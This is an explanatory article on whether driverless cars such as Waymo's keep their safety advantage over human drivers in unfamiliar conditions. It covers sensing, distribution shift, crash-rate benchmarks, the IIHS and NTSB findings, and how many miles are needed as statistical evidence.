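# Will self-driving cars stay safer than human drivers in conditions they have not met?

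## How a driverless car works, and what unfamiliar conditions do to it

In a driverless car, an automated driving system made up of sensors, computers and software does all the driving. The best-known examples are Waymo's taxis. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. It also supplies most of the evidence on how safe driverless cars are. Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do in the cities where researchers have compared them.

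Self-driving cars' safety advantage over human drivers has two parts, which carry over to new conditions to different degrees, so there is no single answer to whether it would last in a snowstorm or in a city new to the cars.

One part of a driverless car's safety is freedom from lapses. Human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", says the institute's president, David Harkey. Computers don't have these lapses, whatever the driving conditions. The car can have other faults, such as a blurred camera or a loose sensor mounting, but those are a separate problem. The other part is competence at tasks such as picking out a pedestrian through spray, braking on ice and following a lane that roadworks have moved. Engineers build or train this competence for particular conditions, and they have to demonstrate it again when the conditions change.

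Waymo's preparation for snow suggests that a driverless car's skill in rain does not simply carry over to snow. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reports that its system already copes with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but the company treats snow as a new range of conditions, from a light dusting to a complete whiteout. Its engineers collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and they test on closed courses and in simulation before the company opens a winter service.

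In unfamiliar conditions, a driverless car still has an advantage over human drivers because it can avoid the crashes that tired and distracted people cause. But it may also drive less competently than it does in familiar conditions, which would offset some or all of that advantage. The size of this loss is unknown.

### A pedestrian steps out in the rain

Suppose that it is dusk and raining hard, and a pedestrian steps into the road from between two parked cars, thirty metres ahead.

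The sixth generation of Waymo's system, as announced, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and microphones for sirens (Waymo, 2024). Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light or the outline of a coat. However, they depend on light from the scene, and a drop on the lens or glare from oncoming headlights can hide a pedestrian. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture from reflections of its own laser light, so it doesn't need daylight. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera. The cameras also have cleaning systems, and Waymo (2026) says lidar and radar compensate when a camera's view is poor. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and neither 2026 post gives a detection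 rate for pedestrians in rain.

The car also carries a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crossings and signs, made in advance. Waymo treats this map as a "prior", a starting assumption that live sensor data can correct. On a wet road where reflections hide the lane markings, the map still gives the lane's position, but it does not show where pedestrians are.

From here the classical sequence has four steps, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out:

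1. Perception turns the sensor data into an account of what is around the car: a pedestrian, at this position, moving left at walking pace.
2. Prediction forecasts where everyone will go over the next several seconds. The pedestrian may carry on across, stop, or step back.
3. The planner decides where the car goes next, given those forecasts. It might brake in its lane, or brake and steer, depending on whether there is a cyclist alongside.
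4. Control converts the chosen path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Rain can cause problems at each of these steps. It can weaken or clutter the sensor data that perception uses. It can make prediction less accurate, because people hurrying out of the rain with their heads down move differently than they would in dry weather. It also lengthens the stopping distance, so a plan that leaves enough room to brake on a dry road may not leave enough on a wet one. Waymo's system lowers its speed and adjusts its acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip, which addresses the longer stopping distance but not the sensor or prediction problems.

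### Which parts developers train from data

Developers usually build perception and prediction by training a neural network on many examples, adjusting its internal settings until its outputs match the right answers. Planning used to consist largely of hand-written rules and explicit calculation, but developers increasingly train it too. Control remains mostly conventional engineering.

In unfamiliar conditions, hand-written rules fail in cases their authors did not foresee, while learned components fail where their training data were thin or misleading. Another engineer can read a rule and notice the missing case, but nobody can find the gaps in a learned component by reading its network, so engineers have to find them by testing.

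Systems also differ in how their parts connect. In a modular system, each part has its own task and its own measure of success, and engineers can inspect or replace one without changing the rest. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find the weakness of this design in the connections between parts. Developers may tune perception to score well at detecting objects, which is only loosely related to driving well, and its output may omit something the planner needs. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not record that the person is looking at a phone.

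Developers of end-to-end systems respond to this by training the whole chain together, from sensor data to a path or steering command, and judging every part by the driving that results. In its narrowest sense, "end-to-end" means a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, but Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems keep recognisable internal structure, including maps of the scene and lists of objects.

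Waymo's current design is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, that handles scenes needing interpretation. The post gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the sensible choice is to turn around even if the lane past it is physically clear. Both components feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The training signal runs through the whole model, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, and a separate layer of software checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two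 companies' approaches differ less than their public dispute suggests.

Developers still disagree about the architecture. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, while Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building on that approach. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo's head start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the matter. In unfamiliar conditions, the architecture probably matters less than whether the system detects what is around it. Thirumalai said of sensors, "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." A checking layer, for example, can reject a path that would hit a pedestrian only if the system has detected the pedestrian.

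### Automation levels and the operational design domain

In public discussion, people confuse cars that drive themselves with cars that help a driver, and they draw many wrong conclusions as a result. The standard terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines levels of automation from 0 to 5, two of which matter most here.

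At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human driver watches the road and corrects the system. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. SAE International says a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, which is why the driver has to supervise. At Level 3 the person need not watch the road but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving, and if it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) without help from anyone in the car. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive wherever and whenever a competent human could, but none exists.

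An example from SAE International shows why results at one level do not apply to the other. A faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in slow traffic. In a Level 2 car, the driver notices and corrects the steering or switches the feature off. In a Level 4 car, the system has to detect the drift, correct it and bring the car to a safe state. The Level 2 car's crash record therefore reflects the driver and the system together. If a Level 2 system misses the pedestrian in the rain and the driver brakes, there is no crash to count, and the miss may not appear in the statistics. IIHS also warns that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much, so a poor Level 2 record may reflect the supervision more than the software. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it is driverless a "false summit". The company has an interest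 in that view, but the argument about what the records measure does not depend on it.

The level also doesn't measure skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, and SAE International notes that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is technically much more demanding. Knowing what a system can do requires both its level and its operational design domain, which covers the roads, places, speeds, times and weather in which it is approved to drive. The manufacturer sets this domain. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle restricted to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must be met at once, so a car approved to drive on a certain street at night is outside its domain there if the snow is heavier than its limit.

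The domain is a poor guide to what the car can and cannot handle. Its limits can reflect commercial choices, as SAE International acknowledges, so a city's absence from the domain does not prove that the car would drive badly there. More important for safety, a condition inside the domain can still be unfamiliar to the software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain and a rare European sign is inside it. But the training images may include so few examples of the rare sign that the software never learns it, even though the car is approved to drive where the sign appears.

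### Four ways in which conditions can shift

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which it now operates. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. Each input x, such as a camera image, has a correct answer y, such as "cyclist". The training data follow a joint probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each pair occurs. A shift occurs when the distribution in use differs from the one in training, and an input or situation unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. On the road, a shift can arise in at least four ways.

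**Changed inputs.** Fog lowers the contrast of camera images, and the software was trained on few like them. The right answer for each scene stays the same, because a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that developers trained on daytime images and then used at night. An ageing camera can cause the same kind of shift on a clear day.

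**The meaning of a familiar input can change.** If a police officer in the junction holds up a palm, a car facing a green light should stop, even though the light looks the same as always. Here P(y|x), the relation between the input and the correct response, changes. This classification depends on what counts as the input. If the officer is included, "obey the officer over the light" can be seen as a fixed rule that the system rarely meets. Either way, software that has learned to link green with "go" needs some way of giving the officer priority. Waymo uses its slower, Gemini-trained component for hand signals of this kind.

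Sometimes new conditions differ from the training data only in how often the car meets each kind of thing. Suppose the car moves to a city with five times as many cyclists, who look and ride like those in the training data. P(y), the frequency of each kind of thing, changes, while P(x|y), the appearance of each kind, stays the same. A weakness with cyclists that used to cause a problem about once a month now causes one about every week.

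A driverless car's own errors can put it in an unfamiliar situation, even on a street it has driven many times and in familiar weather. Much planning software learns by imitating good driving, which provides few examples of a car half a metre too far to the left. If a small error puts the car there, its next decision is less reliable, which can lead to a larger error. Guan and colleagues trace this problem back to early imitation systems.

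A car that moves to a new place tends to meet several of these changes at once. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts all differ from what its designers expected. Evidence that the car can handle British rain would not show that it can handle roundabouts.

### Why a high average can hide a failure

Developers commonly measure a learned component by its average error over a test set. For each of n test examples, they score the loss L between the system's output f(xᵢ) and the right answer yᵢ, then average the scores. Tamang and colleagues write this measured risk as (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). With enough data, it approaches the true risk, provided that the test examples come from the same distribution as the conditions the car drives in. If those conditions shift, this guarantee no longer holds.

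The average also weights each condition by how often it occurs in the test. A hypothetical example involves two perception systems and two cities, with fog in 1% of scenes in one city and 20% in the other.

| | Fails in clear scenes | Fails in fog | Overall, 1% fog | Overall, 20% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10% | 10% | 0.20% | 2.08% |
| System B | 0.05% | 14% | 0.19% | 2.84% |

In the first city both systems are right about 99.8% of the time, even though each fails at least one time in ten in fog. In the second city, the overall failure rate of each system is more than ten times higher, with no change to the software. A developer who chose between them by their average in the first city would pick B, which is the worse one in fog. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar mechanism within a single model, where developers choose the training settings that give the best overall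 score and the resulting model has failed to learn one particular sign.

An average also doesn't separate serious errors from harmless ones. A common score for planners is the distance between the path the software proposes and the path a human driver took. Guan and colleagues warn that such scores often fail to capture collisions or recovery from mistakes. A car can follow a path close to the human's almost everywhere and still hit a pedestrian.

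Reporting results for each condition separately helps, but a test set will contain few examples of rare conditions. In a test of 10,000 scenes from the first city, only about 100 have fog. A system that fails in 1% of foggy scenes would have a better than one-in-three chance of handling all 100 without an error.

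## Reading the crash record

A crash record, like a test-set average, mixes easy and hard conditions, but it covers real collisions, including kinds no engineer thought to test for. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. How far to trust those percentages depends on what Waymo counted and what it compared the count with.

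### How Waymo gets to 82%

The 82% covers any crash in which someone reported an injury, whether that person was in the Waymo, in another car or on foot, and whoever was at fault. Waymo also reports much smaller bumps. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its rule, the Standing General Order, covered any physical contact until June 2025. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police over such light contact, so comparing all contacts would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. Injuries and airbag deployments are a fairer basis for comparison because police files and company reports both record them.

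Crash rates for human drivers and self-driving fleets also need to be in the same unit. American police records for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash count covers only its own vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by about three-quarters.

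Waymo builds a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving in the same places. It starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.4. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, twice as high, because people would crash that often on the fleet's mix of streets.

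Waymo also corrects for crashes that are never reported to police. IIHS notes that drivers often keep quiet about crashes to avoid higher insurance premiums, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The company acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

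After these steps, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.67. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 at the benchmark rate.

Chance matters most where crashes are few. Waymo's published figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected. A fleet with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had 3, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, it is roughly 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance, so the true reduction can lie well outside them if the benchmark is wrong.

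### An outside count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate count for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering July 2021 to December 2024. The institute has released the paper as a preprint and submitted it to a journal.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that all operators had filed with NHTSA. Many were duplicates. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, each had to report every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, or with a person driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

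They then read all 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no costly sensors or famous name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups as "police-reportable". Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these 159 crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, which is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). Nobody died in the 64 crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over that distance.

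The researchers say their sorting was subjective, but they would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor to remove the gap. That would bring Waymo's count up to the roughly 203 police-reportable crashes expected at the human rate. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of all the incidents they had dismissed. If 16% of Waymo's dismissed incidents belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human one. If only the definite cases were counted, it would be about 88% lower.

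Teoh and colleagues also built a different benchmark by dividing all police-reported crashes in an urban area by all the miles people drove there, excluding interstates and freeways. They did not correct for unreported crashes or weight the figure by neighbourhood. Their benchmarks for injury crashes are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's are 1.95 and 2.49. Waymo's correction for under-reporting accounts for almost all of both differences. In San Francisco, however, their figure is 1.27 and Waymo's is 6.71, which is still more than three times as high after allowing for the correction. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself and weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach is closer to the right comparison in principle, but it makes the San Francisco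 result depend heavily on the weighting. The pooled result depends on the weighting much less, since Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes even with their lower benchmark.

IIHS judged the crashes and built the benchmark independently of Waymo, but it had to rely on the company for the raw data. The driverless mileage is Waymo's own figure, and operators write the crash narratives. Two of the three researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had co-written a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo staff. A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirms the company's earlier analyses. It does support them, but it could not have revealed an error in the mileage.

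The narratives may be biased in the operator's favour. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of reports and checked its answers against separate data fields. The recorded contact points showed the automated car striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. That wording may mislead human readers less, and the bias concerns who hit whom more than whether a crash happened, but judgements of blame drawn from these narratives still call for care.

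Insurance claims data don't depend on police files or crash narratives. Waymo reports that a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The second comparison answers the common objection that the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment.

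### Which crashes the cars avoid

The size of the gain varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the results for selected types of injury crash in Waymo's data to June 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
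| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. The reduction in injury crashes at intersections has been stable. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had already found a 96% reduction over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. They found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

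Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have, and in most of them another vehicle runs into the Waymo. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead in 2 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into them 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, though the interval just includes no difference. Even when a driverless car brakes early and smoothly, the driver behind still has to stop. Braking too abruptly could make these crashes more likely, though Jang found no sign of this in the data. Drivers behind also take longer to stop on ice, so even a faultless car would probably be hit from behind more often in winter.

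Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than safer driving. A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had no one in them. Jang estimated the effect by comparing the share of fairly severe crashes that injured someone, which was 66% for human-driven cars, 28% for all driverless cars, and 44% for driverless cars with people in them. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless cars.

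Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. That is a good answer about the number of crashes, but the injury figures still somewhat overstate how much better the cars drive, so the airbag and police-reportable figures are the better guide.

### How much of the gain comes from attention

Self-driving cars don't drive drunk or distracted, and this part of their safety advantage should carry over to new conditions. Nobody has measured its size directly, because that would require a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo points out that there are no reliable figures for how many miles such drivers cover.

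An older estimate starts from the causes of human crashes. In IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers led by Alexandra Mueller analyzed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from a national survey. They attributed 23% to sensing and perceiving errors alone, which include distraction and blocked views. Another 10% involved incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. If self-driving cars avoided all of these crashes but otherwise drove as people do, about a third of crashes would disappear.

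Waymo's measured reduction is at least twice that. The comparison is loose, because Mueller's team imagined every car driving itself and sampled only crashes serious enough for a tow truck and an ambulance. Their 23% also leaves out crashes in which inattention combined with something else, such as a driver speeding while reading a text message, so attention could matter in more than a third of crashes. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that constant attention is not the only reason Waymo's cars crash less.

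Much of the rest probably comes from caution. Planning and decision errors, such as speeding or making an illegal manoeuvre, contributed to about 40% of the crashes in the 2020 study. The researchers concluded that self-driving cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to prevent most crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. This caution only partly carries over to new conditions. A car can obey the speed limit in a new city as easily as in a familiar one, but choosing a safe speed on an icy bend depends on how well it estimates its grip.

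A comparison of two companies in San Francisco supports the same view. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), driverless cars from Cruise crashed considerably more often per mile there than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023. Its cars also had no risk of drunk or drowsy driving, so weak driving can cancel that whole advantage even in ordinary city traffic.

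### An imaginary driver who never looks away

Waymo has tried to isolate the effect of attention through simulation. Its engineers modeled a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). Waymo (2022) presents this as an ideal human state, and no real person keeps it up all the time.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with the NIEON model in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one of the original drivers and drove until another road user did something unexpected, such as running a red light. The researchers then ran the emergency twice, once with each system responding. The NIEON model brakes or steers after a delay based on how attentive people respond. The delay varies with how the danger develops, because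 people react differently to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that edges out slowly.

Sixteen reconstructions led to such an emergency. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the attentive model prevented 10. The software cut the total risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model cut it by 84%. A difference of two collisions in sixteen is too small to show that the software avoids collisions better, although its injury risk was lower than the model's in every case.

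The model of an attentive driver, one who is sober, awake and watching the road, achieved most of the benefit in these emergencies. But it starts each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from attention and how much from the software's careful driving beforehand. The cases may also overstate the benefit of attention, since the police had recorded many of the original drivers as impaired. All four researchers worked for Waymo.

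Waymo uses the same model to set the standard its software must meet before release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can make the test stricter or easier by changing the model's response time. A claim that the car beats an attentive human therefore depends on the response time assumed for that human.

### The collision in Santa Monica

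At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The day was clear and dry. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing on the other side of the road and hurried across in front of it. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

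There is no sign that the car was slow to react, but the NTSB has not yet published the speed at impact or the time between the girl coming into view and the car braking. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether an attentive driver would have done better or worse.

The NIEON model covers only part of the question in any case, because it takes the Waymo's speed of 17 mph as given. The limit on that stretch was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and children were arriving for school. A car at 17 mph covers about 7.6 metres a second. At 12 mph it needs half the distance to brake and has more time before it reaches the gap. A careful parent who knows the street might well have slowed to 12 mph. In 2020 IIHS had recommended that self-driving cars drive more slowly than people do in places like this, where there are many pedestrians.

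The crash involving the girl is presumably one of the 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark. That is a very good result overall, but the car may still have been going too fast for the street in some of those 7 crashes.

### Missing companies and missing conditions

Almost none of this extends to Waymo's rivals, such as Tesla and Zoox. Teoh and colleagues say that companies other than Waymo publish very little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to. They found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate. Chinese companies do not report their crashes in China to NHTSA, so American data does not cover those crashes.

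Jang's method works without the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. In a set covering every operator that files with NHTSA, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a smaller share of one type does not mean fewer crashes overall. Waymo also accounts for at least 79% of the set. With Waymo removed, the automated cars still seemed to run into the vehicle ahead much less often than people do, though this finding is based on few cases.

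Waymo leaves out of its crash record any crash in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police data count vehicles. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, neither the count nor the benchmark would include the Waymo. The record also combines data from every version of the software since the service began, although most of the miles are recent.

For unfamiliar conditions, the comparison's more serious gaps are in roads, weather and time of day. It covers only surface streets, while freeways account for 22% of the police-reported human crashes in the IIHS areas. It includes no appreciable snow for either Waymo or human drivers. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In the IIHS sample, 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that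 Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night. Since crash rates are generally higher late at night, the missing adjustment may make Waymo look less safe than it is relative to human drivers.

Weather could bias the comparison in the other direction. The human benchmark includes driving in every storm of the year, so an operator that keeps its cars off the road in the worst storms avoids risks that the benchmark counts. Nobody can check the size of this effect from the published figures, because they don't break down Waymo's miles or the human miles by weather. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 2 happened on a wet road.

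## Working out how much evidence a new condition needs

Those two wet-road crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because no one outside Waymo knows how many miles its cars had driven on wet roads. To judge whether a car is safe in snow or on unlit country roads, an assessor needs to know how far it has driven in those conditions and how far it would have to drive in them before its crash record meant much. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the second distance, which for serious crashes is usually far longer than the first.

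### Dividing the miles into cells

The procedure starts by dividing all the driving into cells, each a combination of road type, speed, weather, light and the kinds of road user present. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a cell in which version 5.2 of the software drives at 10 to 15 metres per second through a city junction with traffic lights, by day and in dry conditions.

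Cars move between cells all the time. In the example's made-up log, a car reaches 15.1 metres per second, which puts it in the next cell for a single entry before it slows and returns to the previous one. The operator therefore has to record conditions continuously, because a monthly total for each city is too coarse. A large American field trial of connected vehicles set a precedent by recording sensor data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts later labelled the recordings with road shape, lighting and weather.

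Standard vocabularies help operators and regulators define their cells the same way. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) cites two, an ISO specification for describing operational design domains and a British taxonomy, PAS 1883:2020. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a third, a lexicon from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

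The assessor then compares the share of old miles in each cell with the share expected in the new place, and marks every cell that has no old miles. How finely to divide the conditions is a matter of judgement. Five road types, four speed bands, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four mixes of road users make 1,200 cells. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would average about 226,000 per cell, with far fewer in the unusual ones. But with only a few cells, a weakness in fog would be hidden in an average for "bad weather". It makes sense to separate conditions where there is a physical reason to expect a different risk, such as grip or visibility, and to group the rest.

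### Applying the old record to a new mix

The overall crash rate is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's share of the miles times its crash rate:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Waymo weights its human benchmark by neighbourhood in the same way. Its cars' own injury-crash rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If half their miles were in Los Angeles, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.74.

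The same sum gives a forecast for a new place, provided that the rate in each cell stays the same. The assessor keeps the old rates rᵢ and replaces the old shares wᵢ with the new ones, vᵢ. This is equivalent to counting each old crash vᵢ/wᵢ times, which is why statisticians call it importance weighting. Here is an invented example of a move to a colder, wetter city:

| City streets | Share of old miles | Share of new miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Weight |
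|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Dry, night | 35% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 15% | 2.0 | 3 |
| Snow | 0% | 20% | unknown | undefined |

The old overall rate is 0.68. In the new city, the dry and rainy cells contribute 0.70, and snow adds a fifth of its own unknown rate. The total is 1.10 if snow is as risky as heavy rain and 2.70 if it is five times as risky. The old record can't distinguish between these totals because it contains no snow, so the weight for snow would be its 20% share in the new city divided by zero. Leaving snow out and scaling up the other cells gives 0.88, but this assumes that snow is about as safe as the average of those three cells.

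Cells with little data cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the old record covers 50 million miles, of which heavy rain accounts for 2.5 million miles and 5 crashes. The 95% interval for the heavy-rain crash rate runs from about 0.65 to 4.7 per million miles. At the old share of 5% of miles, heavy rain contributes between 0.03 and 0.23 to the total rate, so this uncertainty hardly matters. At 15%, it contributes between 0.10 and 0.70, and most of the uncertainty about the new city's total rate comes from the heavy-rain estimate, which is based on only five crashes.

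Importance weighting also assumes that "heavy rain" means the same thing in both places. If drains in the new city overflow, "heavy rain" there includes flooded roads, and the old rate is wrong for them. Reweighting corrects only for changes in how often each condition occurs. According to Tamang and colleagues, even domain adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a trained model using unlabelled data from the new setting, needs the new data to overlap with the old.

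### What a clean record proves

For a cell with some miles but no crashes, the estimated crash rate is zero, which is not credible. A more useful figure is the highest crash rate that is still plausible after that many miles without a crash.

Suppose crashes happen independently of one another, with the same small probability r on every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

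e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a crash, the upper limit is 3 crashes per million miles. The car may be much safer than that, but a car with a higher crash rate would have been unlikely to get this far without a crash. Each crash raises the limit, to about 4.7/n after one crash in n miles, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

### The 275 million miles

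The best-known use of this bound is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, counting all vehicles, including motorcycles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the fleet would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years.

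Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases. Their results for three kinds of event, at 95% confidence, were:

| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

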